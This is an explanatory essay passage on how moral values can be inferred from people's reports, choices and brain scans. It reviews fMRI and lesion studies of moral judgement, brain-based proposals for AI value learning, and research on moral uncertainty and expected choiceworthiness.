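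In their reports of daily life, liberals and conservatives emphasised somewhat different moral concerns, as their questionnaire scores would suggest. But religious and non-religious participants did not differ in how often they reported moral or immoral acts, even though MFQ-2 scores vary considerably between religious groups. A religion may change what people count as moral without making them behave better or worse by their own standards. These are self-reports, however, and someone who has just been rude may not notice it or may not want to tell the researchers.

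Another source is Reddit's forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe something they did and strangers judge whether they were in the wrong. *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-Life Moral Dilemmas* examined the features of everyday dilemmas in the forum's threads. Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues (2025), in *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas*, later classified the dilemmas and examined how relationships affect them. According to Nautilus, they found 29 types, which they grouped under six themes: honesty, relational obligation, social norms, fairness and proportionality, harm and offence, and feelings.

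A standard trolley case clearly includes only one of these themes, harm. When someone asks the forum whether she was wrong to miss her sister's wedding for a job interview, the answer depends almost entirely on relationships and promises, which trolley cases leave out. An AI assistant is likely to get far more questions like hers than questions about trolleys.

The forum is also a biased source, because people post when they feel unsure or aggrieved, they tell only their side, and the strangers who answer have chosen to spend time judging others. The posts are better evidence of what people argue about than of how often they behave badly.

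### Two readings of the gap

Suppose a man says that it is wrong to hurt strangers for money, and then accepts £5 to let a stranger receive an electric shock. His choice may show what he really values, in which case his statement was poor evidence of his values. Or he may believe that it is wrong, but have failed to act on that belief because he wanted the money.

The first reading has some support, because people give something up when they make a choice with real stakes and usually don't when they only state a judgement. Bostyn and colleagues suggest that answers to hypothetical dilemmas may partly be an attempt to look virtuous. *Hypocritical blame is associated with reduced prosocial motivation*, which uses the shock task to measure conduct, also links hypocrisy in blaming others to a weaker motivation to help them. So when some people express strict moral views, that may be poor evidence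 that they hold strict values.

But the experiments on charity favour the second reading. People who did not think they ought to give would not need an excuse. Even if those who make excuses only want to avoid guilt, that implies they hold a standard by which they would feel guilty.

Neither reading fits the mouse study well. The students could not gain money, so temptation cannot explain why more of them pressed the button in the laboratory. Bostyn and colleagues suggest that people with no experience of such situations may misjudge how they would respond. If so, the imagined choice was a poor prediction, and the gap shows neither hypocrisy nor weakness.

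For a system that infers values from conduct, the choice of reading changes what it learns. The shock task shows why more data of the same kind won't settle the matter. Suppose temptation makes money count *b* times as much as the person thinks it should:

ΔV = b(1 − κ)Δm − κΔs

The price of a shock is now κ/[b(1 − κ)]. A man who accepts a shock to a stranger for 25p may have a κ of 0.20 and no temptation (b = 1), or he may have a κ of 0.50 and give money four times the weight he should (b = 4). If his choices are equally consistent in both cases, he chooses identically at every price, so more choices of this kind would not show which reading is right. A system that adopted the first reading would record that he values the stranger's pain at 25p a shock, while one that adopted the second could record £1.

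A household budgeting assistant would face the same problem if its user gave less when a charity's costs were vague. If it took her donations as evidence of what she wants, it might infer that she prefers to give less and stop looking up the costs. If it assumed that she was making excuses, it would find the figures and show them to her, which might help her act on her beliefs or might nag her into giving money she would rather keep. The second approach is also dangerous because it lets the designer attribute any choice they dislike to weakness.

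To narrow the possibilities with other evidence, the assistant could compare what the user gives when the costs are clear with what she gives when they are vague, and then ask which she would want it to repeat. Her answer is another moral judgement, with the usual weaknesses, and how much reflection it needs before it should count is a separate question. But people's reasons can explain conduct that looks inconsistent from outside, as they did for the participants who switched their choice to spread the shocks more evenly.

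## What does brain research add to what people say and do?

Choices alone can't show whether the man who accepted 25p for a stranger's shock cares little about the stranger's pain or gave in to temptation. fMRI can add evidence from while he is deciding, but it measures neural activity only indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. When neurons become active, the body sends them more oxygen-rich blood than they use, and the signal changes four to six seconds later. Researchers studying morality have to compare this signal between tasks, and most of the difficulty is in interpreting the difference.

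### An fMRI contrast, step by step

Greene's dual-process theory drew its first support from a study by Greene, Sommerville and colleagues (2001), *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*. As Greene (2009) explained in *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction*, fMRI data are too noisy to compare two single stories, so the team needed a set of dilemmas like the footbridge case and another like the switch case. They did not know which features made people respond so differently to the two cases, so they guessed. They called a dilemma "personal" if the act would seriously injure particular people and did more than redirect an existing threat. Pushing the man and stealing one person's organs to save five others both met this definition. The "impersonal" set included the switch case, keeping the money from a lost wallet, and voting for a policy expected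 to cause more deaths than the alternatives. A third set contained choices with no moral content, such as whether to take a bus or a train.

In each of two experiments, nine students each judged 60 dilemmas in a brain scanner. They read each story on two screens and a question on a third, then pressed a button for "appropriate" or "inappropriate". The scanner took an image of the brain every two seconds. The students rested for at least 14 seconds between dilemmas so that blood flow could settle, and the last four images from each rest served as a baseline. The researchers measured activity from eight images around the answer: four before it, one during it and three after it, to allow for the delay between brain activity and the change in blood flow.

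Brains differ in shape, so a computer next aligned everyone's images and blurred them slightly. It then treated each brain as a grid of small cubes, called voxels, which measured 3.75 millimetres along each side in the first experiment. For each voxel, a contrast is a subtraction:

contrast = average signal in personal dilemmas − average signal in impersonal dilemmas

If the signal in one voxel rose 0.5 percent above the baseline for personal dilemmas and 0.2 percent for impersonal ones (invented figures), the contrast would be 0.3 percentage points. The subtraction removes whatever the two tasks share, such as reading and pressing a button, but keeps every difference between them, including those the researcher never considered. For example, stealing someone's organs is more "personal" than keeping a stranger's cash, but it also does far more harm and is easier to picture.

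The last step is to decide which differences are more than noise. A brain contains roughly 25,000 voxels of this size, so a threshold that allows one false alarm in 2,000 would still flag about a dozen by chance. Greene's team used that threshold to look for voxels where brain activity differed among the three sets of dilemmas, and counted only clusters of at least eight such voxels. False alarms seldom cluster, although blurring the images makes them more likely to. The team then compared the sets two at a time within the remaining areas.

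Personal dilemmas produced more activity in the medial frontal gyrus, the posterior cingulate gyrus and the angular gyrus, all of which earlier studies had linked to emotion. They produced less activity in areas linked to working memory, which holds information in mind during reasoning. The second experiment gave nearly the same results, differing only in one of the working-memory areas. A magnetic artefact prevented the team from imaging the orbitofrontal cortex, which some researchers consider important for moral judgement.

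### From an active region to a mental process

Greene and colleagues concluded that personal dilemmas engage people's emotions more than impersonal ones. They based this on activity in brain regions that other researchers had found active during emotional tasks, not on a measurement of emotion itself. Neuroscientists use the term "reverse inference" for concluding that a mental process occurred because a particular brain region was active.

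The earlier studies show how often a region is active when people feel emotion. The inference needs the opposite, which is how likely emotion is when the region is active. Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(emotion | active) = P(active | emotion) × P(emotion) / P(active)

Suppose a brain region is active in 80 percent of tasks that arouse emotion and 40 percent of tasks that don't, and that before the scan we thought emotion was as likely as not. The region would then be active 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 60 percent of the time. Seeing it active would raise the probability of emotion modestly, from 50 percent to 0.40/0.60, or 67 percent. If only 10 percent of unemotional tasks activated the region, the probability would rise to 0.40/0.45, or 89 percent. If 80 percent of them did, it would stay at 50 percent. So even with many studies in which emotion activated the region, we can't judge how strongly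 its activity indicates emotion unless we also know how often it is active without emotion.

The regions in Greene's study are not obviously selective for emotion. The angular gyrus, for instance, borders an area that many studies link to thinking about other people's beliefs, and a story about pushing a man off a bridge may also prompt such thinking. In a small check by Greene's team, five participants named the colours of emotional and neutral words. The emotional words did not significantly activate the emotion-related areas from the main experiment. The team reasonably took this as evidence that the dilemmas did more than expose people to upsetting words. But it also means that emotional material doesn't always activate these areas, so the link between the areas and emotion is too loose to support the argument.

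The conclusion is still plausible, because simpler evidence supports it. For a later study with similar dilemmas, Michael Koenigs, Liane Young and their colleagues asked ten people to rate how emotional the proposed actions were on a scale from 1 to 7. Personal actions averaged 5.9 and impersonal ones 3.0. If the scan was meant to show that the footbridge dilemma is more upsetting than the switch dilemma, asking people showed this at least as well.

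A contrast can't show whether the emotion affects the verdict or merely accompanies it. Greene's team tried to find out using reaction times. If people have a strong feeling against pushing the man, those who approve of pushing him have to overcome it, so they should take longer to answer than those who refuse. In the second experiment, people did take longer to approve of personal harms than to reject them, while the other dilemmas showed no such difference.

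The effect disappeared when McGuire, Langdon and colleagues (2009), in *A reanalysis of the personal/impersonal distinction in moral psychology research*, removed the stories in which fewer than 5 percent of participants approved of the act. Some of these stories offered no good reason for the harm, so almost everyone rejected them quickly, which lowered the average time for rejections. Suppose that people take six seconds over every real dilemma, whatever they decide, and approve half the time. Add four obvious cases to six real ones, and let everyone reject the obvious cases in three seconds. Approvals still take six seconds on average, but rejections now take (3 × 6 + 4 × 3)/7 = 4.3 seconds, although nobody had to overcome anything to approve.

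Greene accepted that the reaction times gave his theory no support, and called the reanalysis "an excellent piece of scientific detective-work". He argued that the theory could still be right even if "personal" poorly describes what triggers the emotional reaction. He also cited newer evidence, including an experiment in which a second mental task slowed utilitarian responses but not deontological ones. Evidence of that kind has been mixed, as the studies of hurried and distracted participants showed.

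### Damage and stimulation

Researchers can test causes more directly when something has changed the brain. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, studied six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which lies low in the middle of the frontal lobes. All six showed less empathy, embarrassment and guilt than normal, although their intelligence was largely intact. These patients should accept more of the harms that most people find upsetting if emotion helps to produce moral verdicts, but should judge as other people do if emotion only follows them.

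The patients with ventromedial damage judged 50 scenarios, as did 12 healthy people and 12 people with damage to other parts of the brain. All three groups gave similar answers to the non-moral and impersonal scenarios. They differed on 13 personal dilemmas that had divided opinion within the comparison groups, such as whether to smother a baby to save several people. The odds that a patient accepted the harm were 4.7 times the odds for a healthy person. If healthy people accepted a harm 20 percent of the time, the patients would accept it 54 percent of the time. Greene later described the result as about five times more utilitarian judgements, which overstates it, since the patients' rate in this example is less than three times the healthy rate.

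The patients were not indifferent to harm, since they unanimously rejected the eight personal acts that almost nobody else accepted, such as abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that without the usual emotional reaction, the patients relied on rules they still knew, including rules against hurting people and for promoting the greater good. These rules conflict only when hurting someone would save others.

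Two other patient studies, cited in *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making*, also found that people with ventromedial damage were more willing to harm one person to benefit a larger number. Brain damage in general does not seem to push people towards utilitarian responses. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) found that patients with damage to the hippocampus, an area important for memory, accepted such harms less often than healthy people.

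This is good evidence that the ventromedial region affects the answers, but weaker evidence that it does so through emotion. *The role of social cognition in decision making* points out that patients with the same damage were more likely than others to reject unfair offers in the ultimatum game, and lost money because they overreacted to unfairness. A simple loss of feeling can't explain both results. Koenigs and colleagues reply that the damage dulls concern for others but leaves frustration poorly controlled. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* reports that these patients also tend to ignore intentions and judge acts by their outcomes. Someone who judged only by outcomes would sacrifice one person for five however upset she felt. Participants were also asked what they would do, not what was right, so the patients may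 differ from other people in what they are willing to do as well as in what they think permissible.

Researchers can't choose which part of the brain a stroke or tumour damages, but they can choose where to apply transcranial magnetic stimulation, which uses a coil against the head to briefly disrupt a small area of a healthy volunteer's brain. In *Disruption of the right temporoparietal junction with transcranial magnetic stimulation*, Young, Camprodon and colleagues (2010) targeted an area above and behind the right ear that people use when they think about what others believe and intend. Suppose a nurse gives a patient what she believes is a fatal dose, but the syringe contains only salt water. Most people would condemn her for trying. The team stimulated the area before participants made their judgements in one experiment and during the judgements in another. In both, participants relied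 less on what the person in the story had been thinking and judged attempted harms more permissible. The team also disrupted a nearby region for comparison, according to MIT News' *Moral judgments can be altered ... by magnets*.

Later results have been less consistent. Leloup, Dongo Miletich and colleagues (2016), in *Cathodal Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation on the Right Temporo-Parietal Junction*, note that stimulating this area sometimes affects judgements of attempted harms and sometimes judgements of accidental ones. The review *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* lists an experiment in which disrupting the area made people less utilitarian in impersonal dilemmas, where nobody's intentions are in doubt. In the same experiment, disrupting the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, in the upper outer part of the frontal lobe, reduced utilitarian decisions in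 personal dilemmas. This gives some support to Greene, Nystrom and colleagues (2004), who in *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment* had linked this region to abstract reasoning and self-control, and had found it more active when people gave utilitarian responses to difficult personal dilemmas. A scan and an intervention that agree are better evidence than either alone, though the intervention still can't show what the region was doing.

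### Can a computer tell which moral concern a person is judging?

Moral foundations theory also makes a claim about the mind that brain research might test. *A functional neuroimaging investigation of Moral Foundations Theory* (Khoudary, Hanna and colleagues, 2022) describes it as proposing specialised modules for authority, loyalty, purity and the other foundations. If the mind does have such modules, judging a betrayal should produce different brain activity from judging a cruelty. For *Moral foundations elicit shared and dissociable cortical activation modulated by political ideology* (2023), Hopp, Amir and colleagues scanned 64 people while they judged short descriptions of moral violations and of breaches of ordinary convention.

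An ordinary comparison of the moral and conventional cases showed activity in areas associated with thinking about other minds. To look for differences between the foundations, the team used multivariate pattern analysis, which analyses the signals from many voxels together. For example, two neighbouring voxels might have signals of 1.2 and 0.8 when someone judges cruelty, and 0.8 and 1.2 when she judges betrayal. The average is 1.0 in both cases, but a program that uses the pattern can distinguish them. Researchers train the program on scans with known labels and test it on new scans. According to UC Santa Barbara, where Hopp worked, the algorithm could reliably identify which foundation a person was judging. Political ideology also affected the patterns.

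Hopp and colleagues found both shared regions and distinct patterns, which gives some support to the idea that moral concerns differ in kind. This is far from showing that the brain has a module for each foundation. Descriptions of cruelty and of disgusting acts differ in imagery as well as morality, and a program trained to sort brain scans will use any difference that improves its accuracy. The team could tell the moral violations apart even by activity in the visual cortex, which suggests that the program was partly detecting what people pictured. Sorting scans into the theory's categories also can't reveal that the theory left one out, just as factor analysis can't find a value that no survey item covers.

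A later preprint by the same group, Hopp, Youk and colleagues' *A sensitive and specific neural signature robustly predicts graded computations of moral wrongness*, looks for a pattern of brain activity that predicts how wrong people judge an act to be. If the pattern holds up, it could help researchers compare how different people reach their verdicts. It can't show that a verdict was mistaken, because researchers need people's own judgements to find and check the pattern. If it indicated "very wrong" and the person answered "slightly wrong", researchers would naturally conclude that the prediction had failed.

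### Three proposals for AI

Some researchers hope to use neuroscience to give an AI system a starting point in its search for human values. Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay proposed in 2017 that these values have three components: mammalian values, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural evolution. *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (Sarma, Safron and Hay, 2018) restates this proposal and adds a variant. The mammalian component comes from affective neuroscience, which studies emotions that humans share with other animals, and consists of play, panic or grief, fear, rage, seeking, lust and care. In the variant, the second component is what humans have built on these emotional systems, such as storytelling, gifts and membership of groups, and the third is what people have concluded by thinking about their values.

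The practical argument for brain research is that it could help an AI learn human values from fewer examples. Suppose a household robot sees a father get up four times in a night when his baby cries. Many motives could explain this, including a dislike of noise or a liking for walks in the dark. A robot that started by assuming that mammals care for their young would need far fewer examples to identify the right one, so it would have fewer chances to do damage while it was still learning.

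No experiment in the paper tests this. It is a position paper that calls for a programme of replications before anyone builds on the underlying findings. The division is also least useful for the questions that are hardest to specify. Rage and lust are motives that people often try to restrain, so someone would still have to decide which mammalian systems a machine should serve. The list of seven also can't be used to decide whether a heavy drinker should wait longer for a liver. Nearly everything that people argue about in that case belongs to the cultural part, which neuroscience describes least well.

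A second proposal, from the field of NeuroAI, is to use brain recordings to infer a person's reward function, the rule by which the brain scores outcomes as better or worse. This would be valuable if it worked, because a brain signal that tracked only concern for the stranger could show whether the man who accepted 25p was indifferent to the stranger or tempted by the money.

But researchers would first have to show that the signal tracked concern and nothing else, which is again the problem of reverse inference. The natural test would be to scan people whose concern for strangers is already known, but researchers know it only from what people say and choose, the same evidence that left the question open. Even a perfect measure of reward might be the wrong target, because people can crave things they don't value, as addicts do.

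The third proposal is to train a language model directly on brain recordings, without interpreting them first. Schwartz, Toneva and Wehbe (2019), in *Inducing brain-relevant bias in natural language processing models*, showed that a language model given further training on brain recordings could learn something about how text relates to brain activity. They studied language in general, and warned that brain recordings are very noisy. Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, tried the same approach with moral judgement, using fMRI data from an earlier study in which people read about moral, immoral and neutral acts and rated each one from 1 to 4. They trained four models to predict activity in 1,024 brain regions from the text, to classify acts in a standard set of moral questions called ETHICS, or both.

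They judged success partly by a "brain score". They fitted a formula that predicts brain activity from a model's internal activity, then measured how closely its predictions correlated with scans they had held back. The best of the original models scored 0.271, which corresponds to about 7 percent of the variation. It scored 0.273 after training on both the moral questions and the scans, and 0.264 and 0.237 after training on the same data in other orders. Adding the scans also didn't make models consistently better at the moral questions. One model averaged 80.6 percent with scans and 79.0 percent without them, but its best run was slightly worse with scans (91.4 percent) than without (91.8 percent).

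The models did not predict activity in the regions associated with moral reasoning any better than in visual regions, which the team had included as controls because they expected no improvement there. The scores may therefore reflect general features of the text rather than its moral content. Karpov and colleagues say that the experiment did not achieve the effect they wanted. It used one set of recordings and small models, the largest with 864 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), so it is weak evidence about what today's far larger models could learn from better data.

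A better experiment might well raise the brain score, but a higher score would mean only that the model had become more like the people in the scanner. If those people recoil from physical contact as well as from killing, the recordings will contain both reactions, with nothing to indicate which one a developer should keep. The participants also rated how wrong each act was by pressing a button. Those ratings cost far less to collect than scans, and a model can learn from them without anyone having to guess what a brain region was doing.

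## What do people do when they are unsure what is right?

A participant who rates an act "slightly wrong" may be certain that it is a minor wrong, or may only suspect that it is a serious one. A single rating, choice or brain scan can't distinguish these two states of mind, although anyone writing a value specification would want to treat them differently.

Moral uncertainty is any doubt about what is morally right, and it can be empirical or normative. Suppose a doctor can't decide whether a man who used to drink heavily should get the next donor liver. If she is unsure because she doesn't know whether he will start drinking again, her uncertainty is empirical, or about the facts. If she knows he will never drink again but still wonders whether his responsibility for his illness should count against him, her uncertainty is normative and would remain even if she knew every fact about the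 case.

### A rule for acting on doubtful moral views

Empirical uncertainty can make it right to choose an option that is certain not to be the best. Kaczmarek and Lloyd give an example in *Moral Uncertainty, Pure Justifiers, and Agent-Centred Options*. A disaster traps 100 miners in one of two shafts, and both are about to flood. Blocking the shaft they are in would save everyone, blocking the other would kill everyone, and doing nothing would kill ten. If the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, blocking one leads to 50 deaths on average, so it is better to do nothing, even though anyone who knew where the miners were would block that shaft.

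Many philosophers want to extend this reasoning to normative uncertainty. Their leading rule is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. Choiceworthiness is how good or bad an act is according to a particular moral view, and credence is how strongly a person believes that view, from 0 to 1. The rule is to multiply each view's credence by the value it gives the act, add up the results, and choose the act with the highest total:

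expected choiceworthiness = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 20 percent chance that eating meat is gravely wrong (−100) and an 80 percent chance that it is harmless (0). Giving it up would be a small loss to her either way (−5).

Eating meat: 0.2 × (−100) + 0.8 × 0 = −20

Abstaining: 0.2 × (−5) + 0.8 × (−5) = −5

She should therefore not eat meat, although she thinks that doing so is probably harmless. Eating meat would be the better choice only if her credence that it is wrong fell below 5 percent. Some philosophers used to argue that people should follow the view they find most likely, in which case she would eat meat. According to Theisen (2024), in *On the Compatibility of Philosophical and Lay Concepts of Moral Uncertainty*, philosophers have largely abandoned that position, including some who once defended it.

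Small changes in the numbers can reverse the result. In Theisen's example, a gynaecologist is 70 percent sure that a 12-week-old fetus has no moral status that would make an abortion wrong. She values performing the abortion at −100 if the fetus has that status, and refusing at −40 if it does not, because refusing would deny the patient control over her reproduction. The expected value of performing the abortion is then −30 and that of refusing is −28, so she should refuse. If she valued an unjustified refusal at −50 instead, the expected value of refusing would be −35, and she should perform the abortion.

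It is hard to justify choosing one of these numbers over the other, and harder when the moral views measure different things, for example if one counts suffering and another counts violations of rights. *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (MacAskill and Ord, 2018) defends the rule only for views that give the size of the differences between acts as well as a ranking, and only where those sizes can be compared between views.

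The second condition matters because changing the units of one view can change the decision. Dividing all the values of the view that condemns eating meat by ten leaves its ranking of acts unchanged, but eating meat now has an expected value of −2 and abstaining −4.1, so the woman should eat meat. Views with extreme values create another problem, called swamping. If she had only 1 percent credence in a view that gave eating meat −10,000, that view would add −100 to the expected value of eating meat and outweigh everything else.

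In *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, Makins traces both problems to how philosophers assign the values. He proposes asking how much a person would desire each option, supposing that a given view were true. All the numbers would then come from one person's desires, which might give them a common scale. Even with a common scale, the rule is not fully specified. In *Decision under normative uncertainty*, Dietrich and Jabarian show that it has several versions when both facts and values are uncertain, and that these versions can recommend different decisions.

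### Do people feel two kinds of doubt?

The rule is a proposal about what people should do. Before asking whether people already follow it, psychologists need to know whether doubt about values is a distinct state of mind or just a vague feeling that a case is difficult. Theisen and Markus Germar developed a questionnaire, the Moral Uncertainty Scale, to find out.

Researchers wrote statements that trace a person's doubt either to the facts, perhaps because some consequences are unclear, or to values, perhaps because conflicting arguments come to mind. Nine philosophers who had published on normative uncertainty rated how well the statements captured it. Ten people without training in philosophy then thought aloud as they responded to the statements, which helped the researchers find and correct ambiguous wording.

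A questionnaire developed on one dilemma might work only for that dilemma. Theisen and Germar therefore asked participants to describe a case that had left them unsure what was right, and to rate the questionnaire's statements with that case in mind. The instructions included examples such as helping a struggling classmate to cheat in an exam. Factor analysis of the answers from 265 people, mostly young adults recruited through German universities, produced three reliable factors: lack of information, unclear consequences and normative uncertainty. With one exception, statements about facts and statements about values fell into separate groups.

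Theisen and Germar preregistered the hypotheses for their next study, meaning they published them before collecting the data. In this study, 402 people each judged eight scenarios that the researchers had written about an oil ship in distress or a company facing public criticism. In the easiest kind of scenario, participants might choose between two climate policies, one known to be 45 percent effective and the other 15 percent. The researchers created empirical uncertainty by making the effectiveness of one option questionable, and normative uncertainty by making the options serve different goals, such as protecting the climate and making work safer.

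The same three factors appeared. Doubtful information mainly raised the scores for empirical uncertainty, and conflicts between goals mainly raised the score for normative uncertainty. But each change also raised the other kind of score somewhat, and the two kinds correlated at 0.78. Theisen and Germar think the scores partly reflect how unsure people are, whatever the reason. Someone who finds a case easy will reject nearly all the statements, while someone who finds it bewildering may accept nearly all of them.

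When the researchers controlled for overall certainty, conflicts between goals hardly affected the empirical scores. Doubtful information still raised the normative score a little, perhaps because doubt about the facts creates a moral question. For example, a manager who doesn't know whether a policy will work also has to decide how much risk it is right to take with other people's safety.

The two kinds of uncertainty are therefore psychologically real, but a high normative score alone is weak evidence that someone's doubts are about values. A researcher would have to compare it with the person's other scores and their overall uncertainty.

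### What do people think they are doubting?

Most people don't seem to think of their moral doubts as doubts about a fact, though saying that someone has 20 percent credence that eating meat is wrong suggests that there is one. Theisen ran two studies in which people interpreted their uncertainty about particular moral issues. In the first, the most common interpretation was ambivalence, or having conflicting attitudes. The next most common was uncertainty about what their own values, or those of their culture, implied. In the second study, he reworded the task to separate these interpretations more clearly, and people chose personal or cultural values in more than two thirds of cases.

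The difference between the studies shows that the exact proportions depend on the wording, but only a minority in each study interpreted their uncertainty as doubt about an objective moral fact. How people wanted to resolve their uncertainty fits this pattern. In the first study, most wanted to become clearer about their own view, while those who believed in objective moral facts were more likely than others to consult science or philosophy. In the second, most chose introspection or expert advice.

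Theisen advises researchers to avoid terms that imply moral facts, and warns that describing moral doubts in percentages could confuse participants. A woman torn between sympathy for animals and love of her family's cooking may have no idea how probable it is that eating meat is wrong. She could probably say how torn she feels, or which consideration seems more important to her.

The philosophers' rule also assumes that people's moral beliefs, including their doubts, affect what they ought to do. Theisen and James Andow tested a related idea by studying moral ignorance, in which someone is certain of a false moral view. They gave 251 people a list of 39 actions and asked them to choose five that they considered morally wrong. Participants said how much they blamed someone for each action. For four of the five, they then learned about the false moral view behind the action. The researchers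 varied whether the wrongdoer had made a proper effort to examine this view and whether the evidence available to him was misleading.

Participants did not treat moral ignorance as an excuse. Even when the wrongdoer had examined his view and been misled by the evidence, blame did not fall significantly further than in the fifth case, a control. In two of the other three cases, blame rose compared with the control. People are more forgiving of other kinds of mistake. An earlier study with a similar method found that people blamed someone less after learning that the act was unintentional.

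This is only indirect evidence about uncertainty. People might judge a father who is certain that beating children is right by a different standard from one who has doubts, because the first may seem callous and the second conscientious. Participants who thought that a wrongdoer was less to blame for his belief also tended to blame him less for his action. Some forms of ignorance might therefore excuse a wrongdoer, although none of those in the experiment did.

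### Does moral confidence behave like probability?

To use a person's moral doubts in an expected-value calculation, we have to treat them as probabilities. Probabilities obey the additivity axiom, which means that if two alternatives can't both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. If a host will serve either tea or coffee, and a guest is 70 percent sure it will be tea, she should be 30 percent sure it will be coffee. Her desires don't have to add up this way, since she might want both drinks very much.

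In *Empirical Evidence for Moral Bayesianism*, Cohen, Nissan-Rozen and Maril used this difference to test whether moral judgements behave more like beliefs or more like desires. A first study of 389 people confirmed that beliefs come closer to additivity than desires do. In the second, 355 people reported beliefs, desires or moral judgements on a slider scored from 0 to 100. One dilemma was whether a country should let African refugees enter or send them back. Each participant rated only one of the two answers, so nobody could make their ratings add up on purpose.

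For each dilemma, the researchers added the average ratings of the two answers and measured how far the total was from 100. For example, if letting the refugees in averaged 62 and sending them back averaged 45, the total would be 107 and the distance 7. The average distance was 7.0 for beliefs, 10.8 for moral judgements and 16.6 for desires. Moral judgements differed significantly from desires but not from beliefs. In a direct comparison, the results favoured the hypothesis that moral judgements resemble beliefs over the hypothesis that they resemble desires by almost ten to one, although the evidence that they match beliefs was inconclusive on its own.

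Averages that add up to 100 don't show that any individual's judgements do. Suppose half the population gave 100 to both answers and the other half gave 0 to both. Each answer would average 50, and the averages would add up to 100, even though every person had violated the axiom.

The wording of the question is also a problem. Cohen and colleagues distinguish certitude, which is how confident someone is in a moral judgement, from importance, which is how right or wrong they think the act is. Many people are as sure that deceiving a friend for profit is wrong as they are that murder is wrong, but they consider murder far worse. The study was meant to measure certitude, but the researchers asked participants how "appropriate" they considered an act (the Hebrew word has a stronger moral sense). A rating of 40 might mean that a participant was 40 percent confident that the act was right, or that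 she was quite sure it was somewhat wrong.

### Doubt about what will happen to other people

There is more evidence about how people act under empirical uncertainty, which affects even dilemmas designed to exclude it. Shou, Olney and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making*, asked people how likely they thought the outcomes in 18 standard dilemmas were, and found that these estimates were related to their choices. In a second study, people were less willing to kill one person to save five if the story said the outcomes "will" happen than if it gave their probability as 100 percent. A participant who refuses to push the man off the footbridge may therefore object to killing him, or may doubt that his body would stop the trolley.

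The effect of uncertainty on generosity depends on what people are unsure about. In *Uncertainty about the impact of social decisions increases prosocial behavior*, Kappes, Nussberger and colleagues (2018) distinguish uncertainty about whether a choice will harm someone from uncertainty about how badly that person would suffer. In their first experiment, 833 people played a version of the dictator game. Each could take $1 and leave a stranger 10 cents, or take 85 cents and leave the stranger 85 cents.

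For some participants, a virtual coin toss determined which option was better for the stranger. They could find out the result for free before choosing. These participants behaved less generously than the others, which fits the earlier finding that people use ambiguity as an excuse not to give. The comparison is slightly unfair to them, because the researchers counted them as generous only if they checked the result and then chose the option better for the stranger.

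Uncertainty about the stranger's income had the opposite effect. Participants who read that the stranger might be poor, rich or somewhere in between were more generous than those who knew that he was rich or knew nothing about his income. They were not significantly less generous than those who knew that he was poor. Other kinds of uncertainty about the stranger, such as whether he was introverted or extroverted, did not make participants more generous than usual.

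A later study found the same pattern outside money games. Participants imagined that they had a contagious flu but felt well enough to work on a project important to their career. They were more likely to say they would stay at home if the story mentioned that they might infect either healthy or vulnerable colleagues. In that case, they were about as likely to say so as people who read that most of their colleagues were vulnerable.

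Kappes and colleagues infer that people who don't know how badly someone would suffer prefer to avoid the worst case. This could also explain why participants in Crockett's experiments gave up more money to spare a stranger from electric shocks than to spare themselves. Some said they knew what they could handle but were less sure about the other person.

But participants in the money game could produce the same results by weighing each outcome by its probability. Being generous costs 15 cents. Suppose a participant would pay up to 60 cents to protect a poor stranger from the worse outcome, but nothing to protect anyone else. If there is a one-in-three chance that the stranger is poor, protecting him is worth 20 cents to her on average, so she is generous, as she would be if she knew he was poor. If the chance is 10 percent, protecting him is worth only 6 cents, so she takes the dollar. Kappes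 and colleagues found no significant increase in generosity when the chance was 10 percent. Their results therefore don't show whether people focus on the worst case or weigh it by its probability.

### Why choices cannot separate credence from importance

This problem is harder when the doubt is moral. A researcher can tell participants the chance that a stranger is poor, but can't tell them the chance that eating meat is wrong. Participants have to estimate that chance themselves, and their judgements depend on both that estimate and how wrong they think eating meat would be.

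Compare the woman who has 20 percent credence that eating meat is gravely wrong (−100) with a friend who has 50 percent credence that it is wrong but would consider it a less serious wrong (−40). If both follow the philosophers' rule, they give the same weight to avoiding meat:

0.2 × 100 = 0.5 × 40 = 20

Both abstain from meat when abstaining means giving up less than 20 and eat it when abstaining means giving up more, so watching them choose a thousand meals would not reveal any difference between them.

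The difference would appear if both women became convinced that eating meat is wrong. Suppose each would lose 60 by abstaining. The first would then abstain, because she counts the wrong as 100, while her friend would continue to eat meat. An AI assistant that had recorded only a weight of 20 could not have predicted this difference.

The first woman also has more reason to think the question through. If giving up meat is a burden of 30, both women eat meat for now. There is a 20 percent chance that settling the question would lead the first woman to give up meat, accepting a burden of 30 to avoid a wrong of 100. Settling it is therefore worth 0.2 × 70 = 14 to her, but only 0.5 × 10 = 5 to her friend. An assistant would need to tell the two women apart to know whom to encourage to reflect before deciding.

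Theisen points out that standard methods in moral psychology have the same limitation. In process dissociation, a low score for concern about outcomes might mean that someone is sure outcomes matter little, or is unsure how much they matter. Similarly, people who chose a compromise in the war dilemmas might have thought it was right, or might have been hedging between two extremes.

Some surveys also let people answer "undecided", an option that language models rarely choose. Offering this option is better than forcing a choice, but "undecided" can mean several things. A doctor may be undecided because two patients seem equally deserving, because she can't settle whether a patient's drinking should count, or because she finds both options unacceptable. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh et al., 2021) turned several explanations of indecision into mathematical models and tested them on survey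 answers about allocating organs.

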